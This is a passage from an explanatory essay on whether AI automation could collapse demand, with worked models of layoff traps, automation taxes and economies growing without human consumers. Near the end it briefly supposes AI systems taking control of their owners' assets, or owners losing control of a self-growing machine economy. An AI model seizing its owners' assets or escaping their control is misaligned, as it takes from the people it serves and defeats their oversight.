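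The result depends heavily on that 15 percent. The same formula gives these levels of output for other rates of investment:

| Share of output invested | Output |
|---|---|
| 15% | 37 |
| 30% | 49 |
| 40% | 63 |
| 50% | 87 |
| 53.5% | 100 |

China has invested around 40 percent of its output for two decades, which shows that very high investment rates are possible. Even that rate would leave output well below 100. For comparison, Citadel put American AI investment at 2 percent of GDP, or $650 billion, in February 2026.

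### Would owners run out of things to buy?

Imas takes the idea that people can have enough of a product from a post by the economist Luis Garicano, who used lighting as an example. Between 1800 and the 1990s, the price of artificial light fell by a factor of about 40,000, but people did not buy 40,000 times as much. One of Imas's readers replied that they do use about 13,000 times as much per head. Together, the two figures imply that spending on light per head fell by about two thirds, which left people with more money for other things. Overall demand would collapse only if owners had enough of everything at once, including things that nobody has invented yet.

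That seems unlikely, and Imas himself says the historical evidence is against it. Past generations could not have imagined spending money on air conditioning, cosmetic surgery or video games, and AI might add longer lives and personal companions to the list. Citadel draws the same lesson from John Maynard Keynes, who predicted in 1930 that people would be productive enough by now to work only 15 hours a week. Productivity rose roughly as much as he predicted, but people bought more instead of taking the extra leisure.

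Keynes's mistake concerned ordinary people, however, and the owners in the model would be very rich. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) combines data on who owns shares with estimates of how much each group spends. An extra dollar of AI profits, once it shows up in share prices, leads to only about 1.6 cents of consumption. This figure cannot simply replace Imas's 0.2, because it is an input for testing a model and describes gains in wealth, which people spend more slowly than income. Still, it makes his assumption about how much owners spend look high. Owners could spend very little even if they still wanted more, as long as their wealth grew faster than they thought of things to buy.

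### What happens to the money they don't spend?

If owners spend little, the outcome depends on what happens to their savings, which is where economists disagree most sharply. In Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, answers "No". He supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI changes the world faster than he thinks plausible. People would then be eager to buy the wonderful new things on offer. Falling prices would make the money people already hold worth more (the Pigou effect), so even those who lost their jobs might spend. The Federal Reserve could create more money, and others would want to invest it. Cowen argues that a liquidity trap requires miserable prospects for both investment and consumption, and an AI boom would offer good ones.

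This argument is based on Say's law, the principle that producing goods creates the income to buy them. Cowen applies it to the AI companies themselves. If billions flow to their owners, somebody must be paying for the output.

The argument works well against Citrini's picture of AI companies that prosper while demand disappears, at least if the disappearance lasts. It gives less reason to think that people without work could buy the output. Cowen goes on to say that prices would have to be low enough for most people to buy "a whole bunch of things", but this doesn't follow, because the buyers could be other companies and a rich minority. Imas points out that prices would stay above zero even if labour were free, because energy, land and raw materials are scarce, and a person with no income or savings couldn't pay them. The Pigou effect helps only people who hold money, and falling prices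 increase the real value of debts.

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Paul Krugman also argues that AI could cause a general slump by disrupting industries only if the losers carried so much debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He accepts that workers and investors who lose from AI would spend less, but he expects higher productivity to lower prices and raise real incomes elsewhere, and the winners to spend more. He cannot think of a case where a new technology caused a general slump through such disruption. The technology boom of the 1990s brought on a recession only when it ended. He sees no evidence that the losers from AI would have that much debt. Citrini tries to supply some in its chapter on mortgages, but the defaults it describes are imaginary. Debts of this kind could well make a recession worse, but they explain a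 permanent shortage of customers less well, since people eventually repay debts or default on them.

So the conclusion depends mainly on the premise that savings stay idle. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), savings are instead turned into machines and other capital. Firms in the simulation create new jobs for people as they automate old ones, and the labour share settles between about 40 and 60 percent, depending on how many jobs they create. A higher labour share moves income towards households that spend more. That shift sustains output in Imas's model but slightly lowers it in the simulation, because more spending leaves less to invest in capital. Too little saving also shrinks the economy in a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues that Imas discusses.

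Experience supports something between the two. American short-term interest rates stayed near zero for seven years after 2008, so the floor on rates is real, and the recovery was slow. But output grew in most of those years. This record gives good reason to expect that a sudden shift of income to owners could cause a long period of weakness, but little reason to expect output to stay halved while owners hoard money. It is harder to say whether there would be enough worth building if consumers wanted little more.

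### Would there be time to adjust?

Citadel's main practical objection to Citrini is that companies can be slow to adopt a technology even if it improves itself quickly, because they have to reorganise, satisfy regulators and sort out who is liable when something goes wrong. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. In early 2026 the share of Americans using AI at work every day was fairly stable, and job advertisements for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* cites Census data that put the share of American firms using AI at 18 percent. Citadel adds that a rush to automate would drive up the price of computing until some human workers were cheaper again, which is also how Restrepo's model works.

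These are good reasons to doubt a crash by 2028. They apply less to superhuman general intelligence, which could do much of the reorganising itself. Citadel asks whether Microsoft Office replaced office workers or helped them, but Office, unlike superhuman general intelligence, could never have done their whole job. A slow change can also end in the same place as a fast one. In Imas's formula, output depends on the final labour share, however long it takes to get there. Speed still matters because a slower change gives wages, prices, investment and laws more time to adjust.

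Laws are perhaps the adjustment people most expect. In Citrini's scenario, Congress argues over a tax on AI computing while federal revenue runs 12 percent below projections, because most of that revenue comes from taxing people's work. Brady thinks politics could change the outcome, since every consumer in a democracy has a vote. Citadel and Imas likewise expect governments to act before things get that bad.

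Governments would have to act on a very large scale. In Imas's example without investment, output stays at 100 only if workers receive 57 percent of income. With a labour share of 5 percent, the government would have to take 52 of the owners' 95 every year and give it to former workers. A transfer of 15 percent of GDP, the size of the American pandemic deficits that Citrini recalls, would raise output from 52 to only about 61 if it were paid for by taxing owners. Governments could also borrow the idle savings and build things with them, or give citizens shares in the machines, which is the remedy Imas prefers. Governments are unlikely to do nothing, but they could plausibly do too little, and Imas doesn't give enough support for his optimism about politics.

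His own answer to whether AI will shrink the economy is "Probably not". Output falls only if machines replace nearly all labour, owners run out of things they want, investment dries up and institutions fail to adapt, and he finds it hard to believe all four would happen together. He does think weak demand could hold growth below the more optimistic forecasts. This seems about right, but the conditions are not independent, since owners who had most of the income might also have the influence to stop governments from taxing it.

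### Falling output and falling welfare

Even if demand holds up, people may be much worse off. In Imas's example, workers earn 60 before AI arrives and about 2.6 after the collapse. If output had stayed at 100, their 5 percent share would have given them 5. Nearly all of their loss comes from their smaller share of income, so a government that kept output at 100 without changing that share would have helped them very little. Measured output might also fall while people became better off, for example if AI gave everyone free medical advice that they used to pay for. For this reason, Imas warns against looking for the human effects of AGI in GDP figures.

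There is a precedent in Britain, where output per person rose while wages stagnated in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. The economist Robert Allen named this period the "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who had described it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky offered it as a middle way between Citrini and its critics. Industry found enough buyers at home and abroad in those decades without raising wages much. Allen thinks America and Britain have been in another such pause since the early 1970s.

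## Why would firms automate away their own customers?

A company that replaces its staff with machines saves their wages but loses whatever they used to spend on its products. For most companies the loss is tiny, because their staff buy nearly everything from somebody else. In March 2026, Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University modelled this in *The AI Layoff Trap*, concluding that competing firms will automate more than is good for their own profits, even if every manager foresees the damage. Their model concerns firms' decisions to automate, while Imas's shows how spending could collapse afterwards. The idea is older. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, recognises Karl Marx's argument that competition forces each firm to do things that are rational for it but ruinous for firms as a whole.

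### One firm's share of the damage

The model has N identical firms selling the same product. Each starts with a fixed number of tasks and one worker on each task. An automated task costs the firm c instead of the wage w, which saves s = w − c. The worker who did it finds another job or receives benefits, and these replace a fraction η of the old pay. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the product, so each automated task reduces spending on it by

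ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

In the basic version, owners spend nothing on the product. Some tasks are also harder to automate than others, so a firm that has already automated a fraction α of its tasks pays an extra kα to integrate the next one, where k measures the friction.

Suppose the wage is 100, a machine costs 30, and k is 100. Workers spend half their income on the product and recover 30 percent of lost pay. Then s, the wage minus the machine's cost, is 70, and ℓ, the sales lost across all firms per automated task, is 35. If 20 firms share customers' spending equally, a firm that automates one more task loses only ℓ/N, or 1.75, in sales. Its 19 rivals together lose the other 33.25.

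Compared with no automation, a firm's profit per task position changes by

sα − ℓᾱ − kα²/2,

where α is the firm's own automation rate and ᾱ is the average rate of all firms. A firm acting alone raises the average by only 1/N as much as it raises its own rate. The next task therefore earns it s − ℓ/N − kα, and it stops when that reaches zero:

α = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k = (70 − 1.75) ÷ 100 ≈ 68 percent.

If all firms chose one rate together, the average would move exactly with it, and they would count the whole loss of 35. The rate that gives them the highest joint profit is

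α = (s − ℓ) ÷ k = (70 − 35) ÷ 100 = 35 percent.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Gain in profit per task position | Workers' income per task position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 6.1 | 75.5 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 4.6 | 63.3 |
| 5 | 63% | 2.2 | 55.9 |
| 20 | 68% | 0.6 | 52.2 |
| Unlimited | 70% | 0 | 51.0 |

Before automation, workers' income was 100. With 20 firms, competition costs the owners nine tenths of what they could have gained from AI, and it costs the workers a good deal more. A single firm would choose 35 percent without any agreement, because every lost sale would be its own. (This is a single employer whose workers are also its customers, which is a different monopoly from a single seller of AI.)

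Foreseeing the loss of customers doesn't stop a firm from automating, because its best rate of automation doesn't depend on what its rivals do. Their layoffs reduce its sales whether or not it automates too, so holding back would only forfeit its own savings.

### When AI is cheap and easy to use

Without any friction, the model can become a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Suppose a machine costs 80, so that automating a task saves 20 but eliminates 35 of spending. Each of the 20 firms still automates everything, because it saves 20 per task and bears only 1.75 of the lost spending. When all of them do this, each ends up 15 per task poorer than if none had automated.

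But owners are trapped in this way only if AI is just slightly cheaper than people. In the example, frictionless automation lowers joint profit only if a machine costs more than 65. If it costs less, owners as a group also want to automate every task.

Falling friction has a similar effect. With the machine still at 30, if k falls from 100 to 70, firms automate 97.5 percent of tasks, although 50 percent would be best for them jointly. At a k of 50 they automate everything, while their joint optimum is 70 percent. At 35 or below, the joint optimum is also 100 percent. Superhuman general intelligence would probably fall in this last range, because it could do much of the integration work itself. Workers' income would drop to 30 per task position while profits rose, so the owners would have no reason to regret automating.

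*The AI Layoff Trap* mentions that the gap disappears when both rates reach the same limit, but says little about this. The model therefore describes firms adopting middling AI with some difficulty much better than it describes the end of human work. In a later version of the abstract, which Ganz quotes, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call it a model of "a transitioning economy".

### Would the market correct itself?

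Layoffs should push wages down, which makes people cheaper to keep. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this with seven firms and a wage that falls by half a percent of its original level for each percent of tasks automated. The firms then automate 44 percent of tasks, but the joint optimum also falls, to 26 percent. If wages fell to the cost of a machine, the gap between the two would close, because automating would save firms nothing.

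Low profits might also correct the problem by driving firms out until the survivors are few enough to feel the damage they do. But when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let firms enter freely after paying a fixed cost, enough entered for the trap to persist in over 94 percent of the cases they calculated. In a frictionless market, the threat of automation can also keep newcomers out, because one more firm would lead all of them to automate fully, and the newcomer could not then recover its cost of entry.

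Better AI makes the gap wider. Suppose a machine produces 50 percent more per task than a person, and customers other than the workers spend 60 per task position. A firm can now take sales from its rivals by automating more than they do, but they all do the same, so none gains share. They would automate 93 percent of tasks, and their profits would be 11 per task position lower than before AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who runs to stay in one place. The effect depends on customers spending a fixed sum however cheap the product becomes. If lower prices attracted spending from elsewhere, as they do when the elasticity of demand is above 1, the extra output would bring in extra revenue.

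*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, a reply to Citrini, raises a common objection to stories of this kind, which is that a downward spiral slows naturally because prices fall and people then buy more. In the layoff model, however, prices already adjust until firms have sold everything they make. Firms lose money because the lost spending lowers the price. With 60 of outside spending, the basic version gives a price of about 98 when firms automate 35 percent of tasks and 86 when they automate 68 percent.

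So the model contains no unsold goods and doesn't show a demand collapse in Imas's sense. Outside customers gain, because the lower price gets them about 14 percent more for their money. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes excess automation as a deadweight loss that benefits nobody, but its totals cover only profits and workers' incomes. Workers do lose, since their income falls by 31 percent between the two rates while the price falls by only 12 percent. Automation can also be wasteful, since near the 68 percent mark a firm spends 98.25 on a machine and its integration to replace someone who may be able to earn only 30 elsewhere.

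The basic version also holds firms' output fixed, which makes the outlook for workers worse than it need be. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, discusses an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which the labour share falls from 60 to 45.2 percent by 2030 while GDP ends up 32.4 percent higher than it would have been without AI. Total labour income would then be almost the same as without AI. If workers as a group lost nothing, ℓ would be zero and there would be no trap. But as automation goes further, output has to grow much more to make up for the falling labour share. At a labour share of 5 percent, output would have to be twelve times as large as without AI to leave workers' total income unchanged.

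### Where the saved wages go

The assumption that owners spend nothing in the sector is obviously false, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax it. If owners spend a fraction h of their profits on the product, each firm behaves as if the number of firms were

N(1 − h) + h.

With 20 firms, if owners spend half their profits this way, the number is 10.5, and automation falls only from 68 to 67 percent of tasks. If they spend 90 percent, the number is 2.9, and firms still automate 58 percent. The joint optimum remains 35 percent, and firms approach it only as the share of profits that owners spend approaches 100 percent. Owners' spending has so little effect because the last task a firm automates saves it only 1.75, which gives owners little more to spend, while the displaced worker spends 35 less.

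Without friction, owners' spending makes up for the lost sales once h reaches ℓ/s, which is one half in the example. This looks easier to meet, but at those prices the owners already want full automation, so there is no gap between what they want and what firms do. In the true prisoner's dilemma, where ℓ is larger than s, owners would have to spend more than all of their profits. Within the model, the result therefore largely holds even when owners spend.

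The model's conclusion is weaker if other people's spending counts too. Of the 100 that a firm stops paying in wages for that last task, 98.25 goes on buying the machine and integrating it. The model leaves this money out, but in a real economy much of it becomes income for AI companies, chip makers, power stations and consultants. If they and their employees spent about 36 percent of the 98.25 on the product, they would replace the missing 35.

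How much of the saved wages would return to firms as sales depends on what the model's one sector represents. If it is a narrow industry such as carmaking, little of the money returns, but there is also little damage. Car workers might spend 2 percent of their income on cars, and with λ at 0.02 firms would automate 69.9 percent of tasks when 68.6 percent would be best for them. If the sector represents the whole economy, λ is large, but so is the share of the saved wages that other people spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modeling a single sector understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. Layoffs do have that effect, but spending by owners and suppliers crosses between industries just as easily. For the economy as a whole, the size of the problem depends on how much less the recipients of the saved wages spend than the workers would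 have.

### How much pay do workers lose?

The other important number is η, the fraction of lost pay that workers recover. If η were 1, the trap would disappear, and if it were above 1 because displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that workers who lose their jobs have large, lasting earnings losses, which suggests that η has been below 1 in the past.

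Hendrickson (2026) argues more optimistically in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* that comparative advantage would let people find work alongside machines that are better at everything. But as Barnett points out, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee them any minimum pay, and η depends on their pay. If a worker's new job pays 30 percent of the old wage, the model's results don't change.

Automating a task is less likely to eliminate a job than the model assumes. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs without replacing the workers. The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. This doesn't contradict Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, who say they have identified a weakness in the economy,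 not a crisis already under way. They propose looking for profits that shrink during mass layoffs in industries with many competitors, such as customer support, since cheaper production should normally raise profits.

### Six remedies, including a tax on automation

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test whether each of six policies would bring the competitive rate down to the joint optimum. The table applies their formulas to the example with 20 firms.

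| Policy | Tasks automated | Best rate for joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises η from 0.3 to 0.6 | 69% | 50% |
| Universal basic income | 68% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 68% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 67% | 35% |
| Agreement among 10 of the 20 firms | 52.5% by members, 68% by the rest | 35% |
| Tax of 33.25 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

Retraining narrows the gap by making each layoff less harmful, although firms then automate slightly more. Payments to people who have lost their jobs work the same way. One example might be the transition insurance that Litan proposes in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

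A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone, raises spending by the same amount whatever any firm does, so it doesn't change a firm's decision to automate. It could even attract new firms and widen the gap. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because if the government takes 30 percent of the gain from automating a task, the firm still wants the other 70 percent.

Giving workers shares in their company hardly helps, because workers would spend most of the money on rivals' goods or elsewhere. A firm that gave its workers a dollar would get back 2.5 cents, so no firm would do it voluntarily.

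Firms could also try to bargain, as the economist Ronald Coase suggested for disputes over such damage. Bargaining with their own workers would not be enough, because most of the lost sales are other firms' sales. A bargain among all 20 firms could work if they kept to it, but a firm that secretly went back to 68 percent would gain 5.5 per task position, while its rivals would together lose 11. Automation is also hard for rivals to observe and for firms to undo. The bargain would look much like a cartel to customers, because the joint optimum comes with higher prices.

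The remaining policy is a tax on each automated task, set at the loss that the task causes to other firms:

ℓ(1 − 1/N) = 35 × 0.95 = 33.25.

Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. It works where the others fail because it changes what the firm earns from automating the next task. The firm now bears 1.75 of the damage through its own lost sales and pays the other 33.25 in tax, so it stops automating at 35 percent.

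Owners might not welcome the tax. It would raise 11.6 per task position, and if the government kept the money, owners would be 5.5 worse off than before AI and worse off than in the trap. If the government returned the money to firms in equal shares, owners would get the full gain of 6.1. If the money went to workers, who spend half their income on the product, owners would gain about 0.3 and workers would have 87 instead of 52. This last option would leave owners almost as well off as in the trap, which makes it the most attractive, at least in theory.

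The government would also have to count automated tasks. *The AI Layoff Trap* suggests using payrolls and purchasing records, and adjusting for imports so that firms don't just move the work abroad. It is unclear how this would apply to a new company that never employed anyone. In the United States, the effective tax rate is 25.5 percent on labour and 5 percent on software and equipment, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). The paper argues that this difference has led companies to automate work that machines do hardly any better than people. A simpler first step might be to tax labour and equipment more equally, which would weaken that incentive without requiring the government to count tasks.

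For very capable AI, the same tax would raise revenue without saving jobs. With k at 35, every task would still be automated at a tax of 33.25 per task. Saving jobs would take a higher rate, which the government would have to justify by concern for workers rather than by the firms' own interests. The model is a poor guide to how high that rate should be. With k at 100, the best rate of automation is zero if a planner gives workers' income at least a third of the total weight. That result is hard to accept as advice, and it arises partly because the model leaves out the customers who gain from lower prices.

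Owners might also want to limit automation because they fear a revolt, whether or not they need workers as customers. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models firms whose separate decisions to automate increase inequality and with it the chance of a successful revolt. A state that serves the owners would then prefer to limit automation, but it can allow more if it gives workers money or suppresses their protests. It chooses repression unless the threat of revolt is quite weak or there is very little capital, and both automation and repression increase as capital accumulates. If the model starts in a democracy, growing automation encourages the owners to support a coup.

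## Can an economy grow without human consumers?

A firm that has replaced its staff still needs buyers. In the small economy where output was 100, workers bought 60 of it. Once machines do all the work, five kinds of buyer could buy that 60 instead: the owners of machines and land, governments, households that live on transfers, firms that invest, and AI systems that buy things for themselves.

No single group has to buy all the output. Suppose output is worth 100, and owners receive all of it as income and pay 30 in tax. They consume 30 of the remaining 70 and invest the other 40 through their firms. The government spends 10 on roads and schools and gives 20 to former workers, who spend it. Total spending is 30 + 40 + 10 + 20 = 100, although nobody earns a wage.

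### Where each buyer's money would come from

Owners would live on profits, rent and interest. They would have plenty of money, so only their wants would limit their consumption. People now consume so little of each extra dollar of stock market wealth that owners would probably not consume another 60 on their own.

Governments can tax, borrow or create money. Without wages to tax, they would have to tax profits, land or computing instead, and the owners would resist. A government also need not spend the money on what its citizens want. Orders for military drones would keep factories as busy as orders for hospital equipment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent people whose labour it no longer needed.

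Households on transfers would get their income from governments, charities or public funds. They would spend nearly all of it, so the size of the payment would limit their spending. The money comes out of somebody else's income, so it adds to demand only if the recipients spend more of it than the people it came from would have. In Imas's model, workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so each dollar moved from owners to workers adds 70 cents of spending in the first round. Imas would pay the money as dividends from a national fund and forbid people to sell their stakes. Otherwise, some would lose them to bad luck or fraud and then have neither wages nor capital.

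Firms pay for investment out of sales, past profits and other people's savings, and they stop investing when they no longer expect a profit. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs* (2025) asks why firms don't respond to weak consumption by investing more and selling to each other. It answers that investment has so far needed people to stay profitable. Cars helped other industries by moving people around, and people with better tools invented the next round of tools. Investment and government spending drove rapid growth for a time in the United States, the Soviet Union and China, but those phases ended. If AI did the inventing, firms might go on finding profitable projects without many human customers. Imas's floor on interest rates matters only if firms run out of such projects, and Cowen is confident that they wouldn't.

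The last kind of buyer is an AI system itself. Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, describes a future, which he attributes to technology billionaires, where AI systems earn cryptocurrency for completing tasks and spend it on energy, memory and processing power. But electricity that a system buys in order to work is intermediate demand, like the flour a baker buys, and it still depends on someone wanting the final product. An AI system would be a final consumer only if it kept some of its earnings and spent them on its own aims.

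Whether an economy could grow without human consumers would depend in large part on the law. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses "A-corps", companies that would hold assets for AI agents but belong to human owners. An owner would be unlikely to let an agent spend the company's assets for its own purposes, so the agent would mostly buy on a person's behalf. The open questions for economists listed in *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) include which institutions markets full of such agents would need.

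### A loop of steel and robots

In *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander considered whether firms and machines could keep an economy going without people. He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a customer wants to drive her child to football. The company then replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with software and robots, raising profits at each step. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy would still build mines, roads and factories and show all the usual signs of growth, but Alexander calls it "utterly pointless".

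Alexander's simplest example has two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product as payment. He gives no figures, but suppose a robot takes 10 tons of steel to build and mines enough ore for 12 tons of steel before wearing out after a year. At a price of 11 tons per robot, both companies gain a ton on every sale. If they use these gains to build more robots, 100 robots produce 1,200 tons of steel, which makes 120 robots for the next year. After ten years there are 619 robots, though nobody outside the two companies has bought anything.

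Alexander doubts that such a loop would form except by accident. The first companies sold to people, later ones sold to those companies, and so on, which means every company exists because a person at the end of the chain wanted something. People also provided the original money, so he thinks they should remain the "stockholders of last resort", though he asks his readers whether this is right. A rich person could pay for a loop but would have no reason to.

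Accidents do happen, however. Two pricing algorithms once raised the price of a book on fly genetics to more than $20 million. Small errors might also add up. If a hundred layers of companies stood between a mine and the nearest human customer, and each slightly misjudged what the next one needed, the mine might end up serving nobody. Alexander doesn't expect this future, because he thinks superintelligence would arrive too suddenly for an economy to form around it.

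The loop's owners could stop its growth by taking the surplus as a dividend. In the first year they would receive 200 tons, and the number of robots would stay at 100. Shares in a company that never pays anything out are worth holding only if a later buyer expects to get something from them. For the loop to grow for ever with no human customers, its owners would have to want growth for its own sake, or lose control of the loop.

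Consumers might also run out of ideas for what to buy. Alexander imagines an economy that spreads across the galaxy to serve the same few billion people. They end up ordering glacier water from Pluto, which would be wasteful but would still count as consumption.

### Would rockets do as well as films?

In the comments on his post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, disputed the common assumption that an economy depends on shoppers. A reader, David Stinson, had objected that humans are capable of final consumption and asked how an AI could do the same.

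Byrnes replied with two thought experiments. In the first, future AGIs want films, cars and smartphones as people do. A growing human population increases both the demand for goods and their supply, and the economy grows with it. A growing population of such AGIs would have the same effect, only faster. In the second, the AGIs want to complete ambitious projects, such as curing cancer, building quantum computers or covering a galaxy with paperclip factories. Byrnes argues that this changes nothing important, because some people already spend their money this way. Jeff Bezos, for example, puts $2 billion a year into his rocket company. Byrnes considers people's preference for video games "incidental, not a pillar of the economy", because if everyone spent their spare cash on rockets instead of films and fast cars, the economy would make rockets.

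Stinson answered that final and intermediate consumption differ in the buyer's intention, not in the type of good. If people spend their own money on rockets and expect no return, the economy is fine. But if every listed company announced it was putting all its funds into rockets, banks and bondholders would have to write down what those companies owed them, and the result would look like a collapse. If AI systems spend as their owners wish, the owners are the real customers. The alternative is that the systems have preferences of their own, and Stinson wanted to see an argument for that.

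Byrnes thought much of this was bookkeeping. Where slavery was legal, the food a farm gave its slaves presumably counted as an intermediate good, like fuel for a tractor. If the same people became servants and ate the same food, the food would count as final consumption and GDP would jump, even though the farm's physical output had not changed.

Byrnes is right about what people buy, since in Imas's model a dollar spent on a rocket supports as much output as a dollar spent on dinner. Stinson is right that somebody has to be willing to pay for the rocket without getting the money back. The thought experiments also assume that the AGIs have money. Human workers earn money because nobody else owns their labour, but in Restrepo's model the owner of the compute receives the pay for a machine's work. An AI that owned nothing could buy what it wanted only if it persuaded its owners to pay or took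 control of their assets.

### Machines that make machines

Whoever the buyers are, an economy can put most of what it produces back into production. The simplest growth model of this kind has one input, capital, which here means machines of every sort, including the ones that make machines:

output = A × capital,

where A is the amount that one unit of capital produces in a year. A fraction s of output goes into new machines, people consume the rest, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year. Capital therefore grows by sA − d, and output grows at the same rate.

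Suppose A is 0.3, s is 0.8 and d is 0.05. An economy with 100 units of capital produces 30 units a year. People consume 6, and the other 24 become new machines. Five units of old machines wear out, which leaves 119 units of capital. The economy grows by 19 percent a year and doubles about every four years, while people consume only a fifth of what it makes.

| Share of output invested | Growth per year | Consumption now | Consumption in 10 years | Consumption in 30 years |
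|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 24 | 27 | 32 |
| 50% | 10% | 15 | 39 | 262 |
| 80% | 19% | 6 | 34 | 1,108 |
| 100% | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a high saving rate, people consume less at first and far more later, but growth is fastest if they never consume anything. If people invested only 15 percent, the rate in Imas's example, the economy would shrink by half a percent a year.

Output in Restrepo's model is also proportional to the stock of machines once human labour is a negligible part of the total. Restrepo lets computing resources increase over time, whereas this economy has to build new machines out of its own output.

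The mathematician John von Neumann presented an older model of this kind at Princeton in 1932. In *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), goods are made "in the first place from each other", as in the loop of steel and robots. Workers appear only through the necessities they consume, which count as an input to production, and all income beyond those necessities is reinvested. Peskin (2019), in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*, points out that the model doesn't distinguish producers from consumers. Von Neumann proved that the economy's interest rate equals its growth rate, which would be 20 percent in the loop.

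An economy grows more slowly when owners consume part of their profits. According to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*, the growth rate equals the return on capital times the share of profits that owners save. In the economy that grows 19 percent a year, capital earns 25 percent a year after accounting for wear, and owners save 76 percent of that (0.25 × 0.76 = 0.19).

Von Neumann's economy shows that growth without consumers is mathematically possible, but not that anyone would choose it. Both models also assume that people invest whatever they don't consume, which rules out a demand collapse. That assumption has some merit here, because if a new machine earned 25 percent a year, firms would borrow to buy more.

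How long the return could stay that high is much less certain. Byrnes compares a factory that builds copies of itself to a cyanobacterium, a microbe that lives on sunlight and can double in a day. These microbes have not covered the Earth, because they run out of room and nutrients. Machines need land, energy and ore, and as these became scarce, each new machine would produce less. In the example, if A fell from 0.3 to 0.0625, investing 80 percent of output would only replace worn-out machines, and growth would stop.

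### When falling wages shrink the capital stock

The saving rate in that model is an assumption, but somebody has to do the saving. In *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015), young workers save out of their wages, so automation that lowers wages can leave the economy with fewer machines and eventually less output.

People in the model live for two periods of roughly 30 to 40 years each. They work when young and live on their savings when old. The economy produces "corn", which stands for everything that can be automated, and "prayers", which stand for services that need people. Producing corn takes capital and computer code. Some workers can write code or provide prayers, and the others can only provide prayers.

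At first, code wears out completely within one period, so each generation has to write its own. Then an invention makes 70 percent of it last into the next period. Programmers' wages rise because their work keeps more of its value. But the old code piles up and competes with new programmers. The paper's example is Junior, a chess program that no human can beat. Once it existed, there was little reason to pay anyone to write a program that beats humans at chess. Programmers go back to producing prayers, whose price falls, and wages fall with it. The young then save less, and they use part of their savings to buy the rights to old code, which leaves less to invest in machines.

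Benzell and colleagues simulated this with different saving rates. The table gives changes from the original level.

| | Young save 20% of income | Young save 85% of income |
|---|---|---|
| National income at its peak | +7.8% | +25.6% |
| National income in the long run | −4.2% | +16.8% |
| Wages in the long run | −24.8% | −2.2% |
| Physical capital in the long run | about −65% | −35.8% |
| Interest rate in the long run | +110.2% | +78.0% |

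With low saving, people who are young when the invention arrives gain the equivalent of 14.2 percent in lifetime living standards, but those born in the long run lose 16.5 percent. With high saving, later generations are better off even though wages end slightly lower, because their savings earn much more.

This is nearly the reverse of Imas's demand collapse, in which output falls because people spend too little. Here it falls because they save too little. Imas points out that his own model supports giving money to people who will spend it, while the other model supports giving it to people who will invest it. He thinks spreading the ownership of capital would help with both problems.

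*Robots Are Us* assumes that all saving comes from wages, and this is its weakest assumption when applied to superhuman general intelligence. In the model, the old sell everything they own to the young and consume the proceeds. If wages vanished entirely, the young could buy nothing, and the next generation would have no machines. In practice companies reinvest profits and rich families leave estates, though how much families save varies widely. Benzell and colleagues acknowledge that the problem would not arise if a single saver lived for ever, or if each generation cared for the next as for itself, because a shortage of capital would raise interest rates and encourage saving. They reject this alternative because they find the evidence against such care "very strong". But a few very rich owners could keep investment going without much concern for their grandchildren, because they would have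 more income than they could spend.

The technology matters too. If code can fully replace physical capital, the decline never happens, because corn output is then proportional to their sum, much as output is proportional to machines in the simpler model. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) also found cases where small improvements in robots hurt later generations and large ones helped them. Both results are encouraging for an economy with superhuman AI, which would be a very large improvement and could design its own equipment.

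In another simulation, where the young save 70 percent of their income, Benzell and colleagues let the share of spending that goes to corn rise from a half to three quarters as code becomes more durable. National income ends up 30.3 percent lower, with 85.8 percent less capital. AI that could take over therapy or coaching might cause a similar shift, since people would spend less on services that need other people.

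### Growth for whom?

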